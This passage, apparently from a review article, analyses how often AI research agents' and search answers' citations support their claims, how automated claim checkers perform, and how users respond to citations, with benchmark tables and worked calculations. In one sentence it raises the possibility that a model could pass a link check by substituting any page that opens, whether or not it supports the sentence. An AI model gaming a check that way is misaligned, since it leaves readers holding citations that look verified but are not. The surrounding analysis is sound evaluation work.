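| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Codex | 100.0 | 96.9 | 91.9 | 54.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7 | 98.9 | 88.3 | 51.8 |
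| Pixtral Large | 16.7 | 100.0 | 64.9 | 51.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0 | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0 | 94.7 | 82.9 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0 | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0 | 80.8 | 60.6 | 34.3 |
| OSS-120B | 40.0 | 83.9 | 68.7 | 24.4 |

For the eleven commercial models, at least 80% of the cited pages were on the right subject, but the share that supported the claims citing them ranged from 39% to 77%. A reader who checks only the subject of each page would miss most of these failures.

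The paper reports 130 questions, but the study may have used fewer. Two of the reported success rates are 96.7% and 16.7%, and no whole number of successes out of 130 rounds to either. All fourteen reported rates are possible with 30 questions, or a multiple of 30.

Onweller and colleagues suggest that models which cite more get a smaller share of their citations right. GPT-5 Mini, for example, produced many citations and had the lowest citation support of the commercial models. But these models differ in many other ways, so changing the amount of searching while keeping the model the same is more informative.

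### Raising the limit on searches

The researchers did this with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, raising the maximum number of tool calls (searches and similar actions) from 2 to 150. The paper does not give the number of citations behind each result, but the rounded percentages from the three checks fit only certain totals. The table includes the smallest total that fits:

| Limit on tool calls | GPT-5.4, supported (%) | Smallest possible number of citations | Claude Opus 4.6, supported (%) | Smallest possible number of citations |
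|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 14 | 80.0 | 5 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 98 | 74.4 | 39 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 135 | 69.2 | 13 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 142 | 61.2 | 49 |
| 70 | 35.5 | 107 | 61.7 | 47 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 43 | 58.7 | 46 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 120 | 57.9 | 19 |

At every limit, more than 92% of links opened and more than 92% of pages were on the right subject. The paper's figure of "approximately 42%" for the fall in support is the average of a 61.9-percentage-point fall for GPT-5.4 and a 22.1-point fall for Claude. Relative to the starting values, support fell by 79% for GPT-5.4 and 28% for Claude.

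GPT-5.4 lost 33 points between 2 and 10 calls, 9 between 10 and 100, and 20 between 100 and 150. The results at low call limits are the least certain. If they rest on 14 citations for GPT-5.4 and 5 for Claude, the 95% confidence intervals are about 52% to 92% and 38% to 96%, respectively. Claude's decline from 10 to 150 calls could also be due to chance, given so few citations.

GPT-5.4's drop from 45.9% to 16.7% is too large to be chance if the citations are independent, but many may come from the same report. In the main comparison, the researchers checked GPT-5.4's links 2,159 times, or about 72 times per question if there were 30 questions. At that rate, 120 citations would fill less than two reports, and one badly written report could account for much of the drop.

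The main comparison also raises a doubt about the result at 150 calls. The commercial models in that comparison made between 73 and 211 tool calls, though the paper does not specify whether this is per report. If it is, GPT-5.4's support rate of 47.7% there is hard to reconcile with 16.7% at a similar number of calls.

Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload: the models still pick suitable pages but confuse facts when they have to combine too many. The error rates for AI-Q's combined summaries make this plausible. But at least four features of the test or the reports could produce a similar pattern:

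- **The length of the page text.** The paper gives the 5,000-character limit only for the subject check. It gives no length for the fact check, and its pseudocode supplies both checks from the same stored page, so the same cut may apply. The opening of a page, about 800 words, is usually enough to recognise the subject but not to find a figure on page 9. If agents with more calls took more details from long documents, their support scores would fall even if every citation were correct.
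- **The matching of sentences and links.** The program assigns a link at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. If an agent that has read more adds more of its own analysis, those sentences count as failures.
- **Harder claims.** An agent with two calls can write little more than what one or two pages state directly. With 150 calls, it may write sentences that combine facts from several pages, and the test compares such a sentence with each cited page separately, so it can fail every time.
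- **The amount of text per source.** An agent with limited space may see less of each page as it adds more pages. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), a test of a small agent, showing the model more text from each source raised the share of supported claims from 45% to 58%. The share rose from 37% to 58% when the researchers supplied the right sources, so choosing better sources was no substitute for showing more of each one.

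A better test would be to check the same number of similar claims at every limit against the complete pages, publish the counts, and also check whether the claims are true.

Even if the percentages are right, more searching may give a reader more supported information in total. If the smallest counts are correct and come from the same number of reports, GPT-5.4's supported citations rose from 11 to 58 as the limit went from 2 to 30 calls, while its unsupported citations rose from 3 to 77. A reader would then have about five times as many supported citations but would need to check all 135 citations to identify them.

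### Why other audits give different rates

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reported much higher citation support for commercial agents on 100 research tasks written by experts in 22 fields. A language model extracted the cited statements and merged those that gave the same fact from the same page. In a separate call, the model judged whether the page's text supported each statement. The cited pages supported 90.2% of the statements from Perplexity, 83.6% from Grok, 81.4% from Gemini and 78.0% from OpenAI.

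A long report can contain many unsupported citations even when a high percentage are supported. Gemini averaged 111 supported citations per task, which at a support rate of 81.4% implies roughly 25 unsupported ones. Grok averaged 8 supported citations and between one and two unsupported ones.

Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, in *DeepTRACE*, audited search tools and research agents in August 2025 with 303 questions. *DeepTRACE*, which appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, records two things for every statement *i* and source *j*: whether the statement cites the source (*C*) and whether the source supports the statement (*S*), with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Citation accuracy is then

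$$\frac{\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}S_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}}$$

A report with four supported citations out of seven scores 57% for citation accuracy. The paper's summary gives a range of 40% to 80% for research agents, but its full results include one lower score, 39.3% for a You.com agent that listed an average of 199 sources. Another You.com agent, with 57 sources, scored 72.3%. Across all the agents, the number of sources had no clear relationship to citation accuracy.

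Three companies' agents appear in both studies:

| Agent | DeepResearch Bench, supported citations (%) | DeepTRACE, supported citations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 78.0 | 79.1 |
| Gemini | 81.4 | 50.3 |
| Perplexity | 90.2 | 58.0 |

A stricter judge alone would probably have lowered OpenAI's score too, unless OpenAI's switch to GPT-5 between the two studies offset the effect. The questions also differ, as more than half of DeepTRACE's are debate questions, many of them leading, such as why alternative energy cannot effectively replace fossil fuels. Such questions invite arguments, which are harder to match with a page than dates or figures. The judging model's verdicts correlated at only 0.62 with those of human annotators, and the paper gives Gemini's score as 50.3% in one place and 40.3% in another.

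DeepTRACE also measures the share of relevant statements that none of the listed sources supports, ranging from 12.5% for OpenAI's agent to 97.5% for Perplexity's. These figures need more caution because, for three of the seven systems in that comparison, the share of relevant statements and the share of unsupported ones add up to exactly 100%. Nothing in the definitions requires this, so it may reflect a calculation error.

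The same reports can score very differently depending on how support is defined. In AI-Q's unmodified reports, 87.6% of the citations fitted their sentences, but only 64.5% of the sentences that needed support had it. The first figure ignores claims without a citation, as DeepResearch Bench does. Du and colleagues' method would also be more lenient on some passages than Onweller and colleagues' program. If a paragraph has four sentences and one link at the end, a language model might extract only the two statements that seem to belong to the link, while the program would check all four sentences.

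Results also depend on the agent. Yu and colleagues report that Open Deep Research scored only 46.8% and Step-DeepResearch only 41.4% on DeepResearch Bench's citation measure. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) points out that none of these benchmarks, which measure whether sources support claims, separately checks whether a cited page ever existed.

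### Questions with one checkable answer

The best evidence that more searching helps comes from BrowseComp, a benchmark OpenAI published in 2025. Each of its 1,266 questions gives several layers of clues to a single short answer. In one, the answer is Plastic Man, and the clues are that the fictional character sometimes speaks to the audience, received help from selfless ascetics and had a television show with fewer than 50 episodes between the 1960s and 1980s.

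OpenRouter's *BrowseComp* (2026) compares the same models with different search limits. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Model | Search provider | 1 turn | 5 turns | 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Perplexity | 35.8 | 66.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Perplexity | 46.3 | 65.2 | 82.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Perplexity | 33.7 | 57.0 | 74.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Parallel | 20.0 | 35.2 | 69.1 |

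Claude's average cost per question rose from $0.14 to $0.99. Some of the gain comes from having enough turns to finish, because a missing answer scores zero. In OpenRouter's Plastic Man example, the model used its only turn on two broad searches and never answered. OpenRouter sells access to models, so it profits from longer runs. It tested some settings on only about 100 questions, but the gains are far too large to be due to chance.

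Stopping early also hurt accuracy in Yu and colleagues' tests. On XBench-DS, a set of 100 questions that require repeated searches, GPT-5-mini stopped too soon on 75 questions and got 41% right overall, while MiroThinker stopped too soon on one and got 73% right. The two models differ in other ways, but the result fits the *DRNOISE* experiment, in which GPT-5.4 often accepted a false article before it had collected the records that disproved it.

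Most of a deep research agent's later steps may find nothing new. In an example from *ScholarQuest* (2026), an agent called PaperScout had to find 11 papers on a method for summarising videos. Its first four searches found nine, and only two later steps found any more, one paper each. PaperScout took 20 steps in all, but two competing systems found only eight and seven papers.

Current models score close to the maximum on BrowseComp. OpenAI lists 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Using several agents at once raises scores further. R&D World (2026) gives 88.0% for one agent running Claude Mythos 5 and 93.3% for a team. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on search limits and citations with these models.

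Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two models in that experiment, scores 83.7% in Steel.dev's *BrowseComp* ranking, but only 54.2% of its claims were supported in the comparison of fourteen models. The two results are compatible because BrowseComp grades a single answer, not citations. Its questions also make errors easy to notice. An agent that considers the wrong cartoon character can check it against each clue, reject it and keep searching, but a research report rarely comes with clues for checking its sentences.

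## Automated checking of claims against sources

A claim checker is a program, usually another language model, that compares the sentences in a research report with the pages they cite. It can find mistakes that the report alone doesn't reveal. The teams that audited Google's AI Overviews and deep research agents used claim checkers to measure how often the cited pages supported the claims. A developer could also run one before the user receives an answer, so that the system can correct or flag the sentences that fail the check.

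A checker can test a citation at five levels, from the easiest to the hardest:

| What to check | What the checker needs | How an Estby citation could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The page exists | A web request | The harbour authority never published a page at that address |
| The page is on topic | Part of the page | The page describes a lighthouse in another town |
| The page supports the claim | The full text | The page covers the tower's architecture but gives no date |
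| The model used the page | Reruns, or access to the model's internals | The model remembered the year and attached a page that agreed |
| The page is reliable | Other sources | The page is the tourist website with the swapped digits |

### Invented and dead links

Checking whether a page exists doesn't require a language model. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, University of Pennsylvania researchers tried to open every address that ten models had cited in answers to 100 research questions. They looked up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, and counted an address as invented if the archive had no copy to show that the page had once existed.

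Depending on the model, 5% to 18% of the addresses were dead and 3% to 13% appeared never to have existed. The archive is incomplete, so some of the apparently invented addresses may have belonged to real pages that it never saved.

Citing more addresses did not consistently raise or lower the share that were apparently invented. Google's Gemini research agent cited 113 addresses per question, and 13.3% of them were apparently invented. The eight models with ordinary search cited between 3 and 24, and their combined rate was 4.8%. OpenAI's research agent cited 41, and its rate was 3.5%. Most of that agent's dead links had once worked, which suggests that it found them in an outdated index. For four other OpenAI models, every dead link was apparently invented, so they may have generated addresses instead of copying them from search results.

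The researchers then gave three models a small program called urlhealth, which tests a link and looks it up in the archive. On 435 questions, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The true rates are probably somewhat higher. The tool could not classify 10% to 20% of the links, often because a website blocked it, and 11% of a sample of these were dead. That would add about 2 percentage points to Claude's rate. The study also lists 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links as probably invented even with the tool, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.6%.

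A model must also act on the tool's results. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model, called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already rejected. Even a capable model could pass the test by replacing a dead link with any page that opens, whether or not it supports the sentence.

References in research papers are harder to check because they can be partly right. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested checkers on real references and on false ones, some with swapped authors, the wrong conference or a slightly altered title. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged 5% of the real references but caught 48% of the false ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91% of the false ones but also flagged 70% of the real ones. When GPT-5.1 could search bibliographic databases, its catch rate rose from 84% to 97%, but its false alarm rate also rose, from 41% to 48%, because it tended to flag a reference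 as soon as one database lacked it. *CiteAudit* (2026) found a similar imbalance in most of the checkers it tested.

### Splitting an answer into claims

To check support, a program first has to decide what counts as one claim. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, made the atomic claim the standard unit. Suppose a model writes: "The Estby lighthouse is 31 metres tall and became automatic in 1978, when its last keeper left." A checker of this type would work as follows:

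1. It splits the sentence into three claims: the lighthouse is 31 metres tall, it became automatic in 1978, and its last keeper left in 1978.
2. It makes each claim understandable alone by replacing "it" with "the Estby lighthouse".
3. It retrieves passages that might support or contradict each claim.
4. It gives a language model one claim and its passages and asks whether the claim is true.
5. It counts the supported claims.

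If *A* is the list of claims in an answer and *C* is the collection of trusted documents, the score is

$$\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\mathbf{1}\left[a\text{ is supported by }C\right]$$

The height and the keeper's departure are supported but the year of automation is not, so the sentence scores 2/3. A stricter method would count the whole sentence as a failure.

Min and colleagues applied this to biographies, with Wikipedia as the trusted collection. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40% mixed supported and unsupported claims. Human checking cost $4 per biography. ChatGPT scored 58%, and Perplexity, which could search the web, scored 71%. Perplexity gave citations for 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones, so a citation did not indicate that a sentence was supported.

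The automated version came within 2 points of the human score, but only with the right variant for each model. One variant was off by 0.4 points for ChatGPT and by 9.9 for Perplexity. The total can also be right when many individual verdicts are wrong. For example, a checker that wrongly accepts 10 of 100 claims and wrongly rejects 10 others still reports the correct total. Such a checker is good enough to compare two models, but a user who wants to know which sentence to distrust needs correct individual verdicts.

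SAFE, a system from 2024, replaced the fixed collection with Google Search. According to *EAVer* (2026), it makes eight model calls and five searches for each relevant claim: two calls to make the claim self-contained and test its relevance, five to write search queries, and one for the verdict. An answer with 40 relevant claims would require 320 calls and 200 searches. Each check takes little compute because SAFE reads only the short extracts in the search results.

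Those extracts are often too short for scientific claims. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested SAFE, which was designed for simpler facts, on claims from deep research reports. SAFE agreed with expert-reviewed labels on 55.9% of the claims, whereas a checker that called every claim "supported" would have scored about 60%. It recognised only 40.6% of the supported claims, and checkers of this kind often reject a claim when their search fails.

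### How well models judge support

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 624 pairs of claims and cited pages. The researchers had deliberately corrupted the claim or citation in about 60% of the pairs. One claim described a Taylor series as a finite sum of terms and cited a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite sum. The page is on topic but contradicts the claim. In the final, human-reviewed labels, 79.3% of the pages were on topic and only 18.4% supported the claim.

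On a combined measure of how well they identified supported claims, the models scored between 0.65 and 0.75 out of 1, and the differences could be chance. But similar scores can conceal different kinds of error. The published results allow only one set of counts for each of these four models, which gives the following rates:

| Checker | Unsupported claims caught (%) | Supported claims wrongly flagged (%) | Relative cost |
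|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97 | 32 | 49 |
| GPT-5-mini | 95 | 33 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 90 | 19 | 1.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 98 | 47 | 1 |

Gemini accepted more bad citations than Claude (49 against 15) but wrongly rejected fewer good ones (22 against 37). Paying 27 times as much for Claude therefore makes sense only if a missed error is much worse than a false alarm. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-mini also helped produce the draft labels, which may have improved their results.

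People and models also disagree about what counts as support. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) examined medical claims with quotations attached as evidence. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, the quotations fully supported 38.9% of Claude Opus 5's claims and 76.3% of GPT-5.4's. Counting partial support raised both figures above 99%. In *GANDR* (2026), a legal checker used four labels: supported, partly supported, unsupported and miscited. It chose the same label as two law-trained annotators on only 45.8% of claims. The checker and the annotators often agreed that a claim had a problem but not on which one. The sample contained equal numbers of each verdict, so it probably included more difficult cases than a typical answer.

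A claim's support can also be spread across several pages. One Estby page might state that the last keeper left on the day the light became automatic, and another that the last keeper left in 1987. Together they support the claim that the light became automatic in 1987, but neither does alone. Qiu and colleagues found that averaging a checker's verdicts on separate passages gave a score of 0.65 on questions that required combining facts. A model given all the passages together scored 0.89, close to the 0.91 of their own method.

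*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) argues that each checking model has its own threshold for what counts as support, and that averaging these thresholds through a vote does not reveal the right one. The paper instead compares checkers with human labels and estimates the remaining error.

### When most flags are wrong

Suppose 11 of 100 claims in an answer are unsupported, which is the rate one audit found for AI Overviews. A checker catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 15% of the rest. It then correctly flags 8.8 claims on average (11 × 0.80) and wrongly flags 13.35 (89 × 0.15). Only about 40% of its 22 flags are right. In general, if *u* is the share of unsupported claims, *r* the share of these that the checker catches and *f* the share of supported claims that it wrongly flags, then

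$$\text{share of flags that are right}=\frac{ur}{ur+(1-u)f}$$

The checker is still useful to a person who reviews the flagged claims, because they can find about nine of the eleven unsupported claims by checking 22 claims instead of 100. About two of the 78 unflagged claims are unsupported, a rate of 3% compared with 11% across all 100. But a system that automatically deleted every flagged claim would remove more supported claims than unsupported ones.

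The rates from Leung and colleagues' test would give worse results. With 11% of claims unsupported, 37% of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's flags would be right, and 27% of Claude Opus 4.6's. The test was full of deliberately misleading citations, so these rates may not apply to ordinary answers. The results also depend heavily on the share of unsupported claims. If it were 43%, as in the audit of health questions, 80% of the flags from the checker in the worked example would be right.

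False alarms are a bigger problem when errors are rare. In *HALLMARK*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 92% of false references and wrongly flagged 16% of valid ones. If 1 in 100 references in submitted papers were false, only about 5% of its flags would be right. Kim and colleagues also tested a two-stage system, in which a rule-based program checks references against databases and passes only the uncertain ones to a language model. This system caught 99% and wrongly flagged 3.7%, so about 21% of its flags would be right under the same assumption. They developed the rule-based program alongside the test, so it may do worse on other data. They conclude that a person has to review every flag.

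### The cost of reading everything again

A deep research agent might produce 40 claims from 50 pages of 4,000 tokens each. Reading the pages once takes 200,000 tokens, while comparing every claim with every page takes 2,000 comparisons and 8 million tokens. At Claude Fable 5.2's list price of $8 per million input tokens, the cost rises from $1.60 to $64. If the pages are already in the provider's cache, the price falls to $0.20 per million tokens, so the 8 million tokens cost $1.60, plus the charge for storing the text.

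As *PremiseCheck* (2026) points out, splitting a text into claims multiplies the expensive calls if a large model has to reread the source for each one. There are several ways to reduce the reading:

| Method | Tokens of source text |
|---|---|
| Compare all 40 claims with all 50 pages | 8,000,000 |
| Compare each claim with the two pages it cites | 320,000 |
| Put all the pages and claims into one input | 200,000 |
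| Compare each claim with the five most relevant pieces of 400 tokens | 80,000 |
| Compare only the ten most important claims with two cited pages each | 80,000 |

Checking only the cited pages reduces the reading by 96% and still tests whether a reader who follows the links will find support. But this method skips claims without a citation and misses contradictions on uncited pages. In the Estby example, all seven cited pages support 1978, but the report that disproves it is among the uncited pages.

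Selecting the most relevant pieces is cheaper still. Zhan and colleagues cut documents into pieces of 15 sentences and used embeddings and a reranker to choose five for each claim. A small model accepted a claim if it was more than 99% confident that a piece supported it, and a larger model judged the other claims. But this makes the checker depend on retrieval again, so it won't read a paragraph that qualifies or retracts a statement if the search misses it.

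Grouping related claims lets a checker read once for several of them. *EAVer* verifies a group directly when it is confident and searches only when it isn't. It used 3.14 searches per answer, while the other search-based system with the fewest searches used 15.62. But a checker can overlook details when it handles more claims per call. When Huang and colleagues had their own checker verify ten claims together instead of one at a time, the cost per claim fell from $1.16 to $0.21, and accuracy fell from 83.4% to 76.3%.

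Limiting the check to high-stakes claims works best when mistakes differ greatly in their consequences. A drug dose deserves a full check, but a museum's opening time may not. A person or another model still has to select the claims to check, and errors in the rest remain.

### Whether the model used the page

Even a perfect support checker can't tell whether a claim came from the source cited for it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) consider a citation unfaithful by design if the system adds it after writing the answer, since a page found later cannot have influenced the text.

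They ran their planted-word test, which Khan and Bhuyan later repeated, on Cohere's Command R+, a model that adds citations as it writes. In one case, they appended the name of an actor in *Rocky* to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, and the model cited that passage for the actor's name.

Among answers that still contained the planted words, the model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for another statement. The 12% rate is the clearest evidence of superficial matching, because a relevant passage may help to answer the question in other ways. It is close to the rate of roughly one in seven that Khan and Bhuyan found for a different model on Wikipedia questions.

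As a control, Wallat and colleagues gave the model only the altered passage. The model reproduced the original statement in 14% to 21% of cases, compared with 30% to 43% when it had passages it had originally cited. Most of the altered passages therefore probably did not contain enough information for the answer. But even with the originally cited passages, the model reproduced the statement less than half the time. Its answers were unstable, which makes the experiment harder to interpret.

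A more direct test would be to change the fact on the cited page. If a developer changed 1987 to 1991 in the harbour authority's report and the model still answered 1987, the model probably did not depend on that report, though it might have taken the year from one of the newspaper articles. Testing 40 claims with two citations each would require 80 reruns. At 200,000 input tokens per run, the total would be 16 million tokens, twice as many as comparing every claim with every page.

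Developers can also examine a model's internal signals to find out which ones affect its citations. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) did this with activation patching, which replaces some of the signals with those from another run. This requires access that users of commercial models don't have. Training search agents by rewarding correct answers does not seem to make their citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan compared three agents trained this way with the model they were trained from and found no improvement in any of them.

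If a reader only wants to confirm a date, a page that supports it is enough, even if the model didn't use that page. Whether the model used the page matters more when a reader trusts a claim because of its source. A link to the harbour authority could make a year the model guessed look official.

### Checking beyond the cited pages

Checking whether a source is right requires other sources, so DeepFact's checker searches for further documents, summarises them and asks detailed follow-up questions about each. It repeats this until it has enough evidence or reaches its budget limit. A claim is labelled as supported only if no equally or more credible source contradicts it.

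To create those labels, Huang and colleagues recruited PhD students to check reports on questions from their own specialties. The researchers hid 143 claims with known answers among the rest, and the students labelled only 60.8% of these correctly. Errors had been planted in 120 of the hidden claims, so the figure mostly measures how often the students caught an error. A student who labelled every hidden claim "unsupported" would have scored 84%.

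The students' accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 90.9% over three further rounds, in which they compared their labels with the verdicts and reasons of increasingly strong AI agents. Some of the gain may have come from seeing the same claims again. The work took more than 400 hours for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim.

The DeepFact checker matched the final labels on 83.4% of claims with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5, compared with 58.5% for the best of the older fact-checking systems. The labels may be biased towards it, because the students had reviewed verdicts from two versions of the checker. On two test sets from other researchers, it matched 84.6% and 82.0% of the original labels.

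The checker's published scores imply that, with GPT-5, it caught about 80% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 8% of the supported ones. If 11% of claims were unsupported, about 55% of its flags would be right. With GPT-4.1, it used about 517,000 input tokens per claim. At $1.16 per claim, checking 40 claims would cost about $46.

A wider search would not necessarily correct the Estby date, because it might only turn up more copies of the error.

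### Errors shared by the writer and the checker

A checker is less useful if it tends to make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the answer. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested for this with questions about medical images. Six models each judged wrong answers from all six, without being told which model had written them. Every model was more likely to accept its own errors than comparable errors by the others, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high.

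Suppose a checker accepts 20% of another model's errors, which corresponds to odds of 0.25. If the odds are 2.3 times as high for its own errors, it would accept about 37% of them. If they are 8.5 times as high, it would accept about 68%. The checker would then catch about 63% or 32% of its own errors, compared with 80% of the other model's. The effect may be smaller when the checker has the source page and does not have to rely on its own knowledge, but it could still misread the page in the same way as the writer.

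Using a model from another company reduces the overlap in mistakes but does not remove it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer make more similar mistakes, and so do more accurate models. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that strong models' mistakes on reasoning problems are harder to catch because their wrong solutions are more consistent and contain fewer obvious slips. Better models may therefore make fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors may go undetected.

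The overlap also limits what a second checker can add. If each of two checkers misses a share *m* of the errors and their misses have correlation *ρ*, both miss

$$m^2+\rho\,m(1-m)$$

If each misses 20% of errors (*m* = 0.2), they both miss 4% of errors when their misses are independent, 12% when their misses have a correlation of 0.5, and 20% when their misses are identical.

Human reviewers can share a checker's mistakes too. In one round of the DeepFact study, when a student and the agent disagreed and one of them was right, the student usually settled on the correct verdict. But both were wrong on 11% of the hidden claims, and the students corrected none of those errors.

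## What people do with citations

A claim checker can flag a weak sentence, but the reader still has to open the cited page and decide what to believe. Browsing records suggest that people rarely open the pages AI Overviews cite. In experiments, citations made people more confident in wrong answers but also helped some people reject those answers.

### How often people open the sources

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) draws on the browsing records of 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked a source cited in an AI Overview on about 1% of visits to a results page that had one. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of these visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* and found that the difference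 in clicks on ordinary results remained after they accounted for the wording of the search and how often each person usually clicks.

The 1% may be too low, because Pew's researchers counted only the first three cited links and collected the overviews in April by running the searches again. Xu and colleagues later found a 16% overlap between the pages cited on different days. For two lists of equal length, that means only about 28% of the original links were still there. If citations changed as much in 2025, the true rate could be closer to 4%.

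Neither analysis proves that AI Overviews caused people to click less, because Google may show the overviews for questions that need fewer clicks anyway. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) tested this with a randomised experiment. They recruited 1,065 desktop users in the United States and had them use a browser extension for two weeks. For one group, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Over 95% of this group either noticed no change or were unsure.

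On searches with a Google overview, people who saw it made 0.38 clicks to other websites per search, while those for whom the extension hid it made 0.61. The overviews therefore reduced clicks by 38%. They also raised the share of searches without any such click from 54% to 72%, an increase of a third. The groups barely differed on searches without an overview, as expected if the overviews caused the difference. Agarwal and Sen later reported slightly larger effects, a 39.8% drop in clicks and a 34.5% rise in the share of searches without one.

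They also report that links inside the overviews received about 8% of all clicks. If that share applies to searches with an overview, it comes to about 3 clicks per 100 searches (0.38 × 0.08), close to the adjusted Pew figure.

Both groups gave almost identical ratings, about 4 out of 5, for their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it. The survey could detect a real change, since a third group that had to use Google's conversational AI Mode gave ratings of around 3. But participants answered it only once, after two weeks, and Agarwal acknowledged in *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, an interview with Seufert, that the survey could have missed small gains in convenience. The experiment also did not measure whether people ended up with correct answers. Many of the lost clicks would probably have been to find an answer,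 not to check one.

People report clicking links far more often than the records show. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, 33% of those who had seen AI search answers said they always or often clicked the links, and another 37% said they sometimes did. The available figures for chatbots are also self-reported. Press Gazette reports that 42% of people who use chatbots for news said in a 2026 survey that they always or often clicked through. The Decoder gives 4% for the same survey, but that is a share of all respondents, most of whom presumably do not get news from chatbots.

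### Citations and trust

If few people open the sources, a citation may work mainly as a sign of quality. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether even a meaningless citation has this effect. Each of the 303 participants asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned them to see zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations to pages that a Google search had found for the answer, while others saw irrelevant citations taken from earlier participants' questions.

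Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be chance. In a separate analysis that also accounted for participants' backgrounds, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by 0.13 (0.39 − 0.27). The paper concludes that citations increase trust even when they are random, but the standard errors on the 0.39 and the 0.27 are about 0.09, so a gain of 0.13 could be chance.

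The design of the experiment is a better argument for that conclusion. Random and relevant citations both appeared as a number in brackets, and participants saw the web address only if they moved the mouse over it, which they did for just 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations. For the other answers, they had no way to tell the two kinds apart, so both should have had the same effect.

The 193 checked answers are also too few to explain the 0.27-point difference between relevant and random citations. Checking would have had to lower trust by almost 3 points per answer, but checked answers with random citations still averaged 7.55. Much of the difference may therefore be due to chance variation between the groups. The analysis treats a participant's ten ratings as independent, which makes such variation look more significant than it is.

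In Ding and colleagues' study, participants trusted answers less when they had checked the citations. But they chose which citations to check, so doubt may have led them to check. Ding and colleagues regard checking as a sign of low trust. Checking also meant only looking at a web address, not opening the page. Researchers would have to assign some people to read the sources to find out whether reading them lowers trust.

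Trust is only a problem when the answer is wrong. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, therefore gave 308 people a mix of right and wrong AI answers to hard yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to real and mostly accurate pages, and some with both. The table shows how often people agreed with the AI:

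| Shown with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right (%) | Agreed when the AI was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 78.2 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 |
| Links | 73.4 | 68.2 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9 | 76.9 |

In the top row, people agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Links alone made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, which is good evidence that citations do more than create false trust. However, the links also raised people's confidence in their final answer when the AI was wrong, from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7.

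Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, people who opened at least one link answered correctly only 37.0% of the time, though this was higher than the 24.2% for those who had links but opened none. Participants chose whether to open links, so part of the gap may exist because those who did were more careful. The pages in this test were mostly accurate, and results could be worse with pages that do not support the answer or that repeat its error.

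### When it makes sense not to check

Checking takes time, and for many questions a mistake costs very little. Let *p* be the probability that an answer is wrong, *d* the probability that a check would reveal the error, and *L* the cost of acting on it. If the check takes *t* hours and the reader values an hour at *w*, it is worth doing when

$$p\,d\,L>t\,w$$

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, tasks in which people opened a link took about a minute longer than those in which they did not, so a minute per page is a plausible assumption. Opening all eight pages cited in a typical AI Overview would then take eight minutes. The other numbers in this example are invented:

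| | Year a lighthouse became automatic | Dose of a drug |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an error | 10% | 10% |
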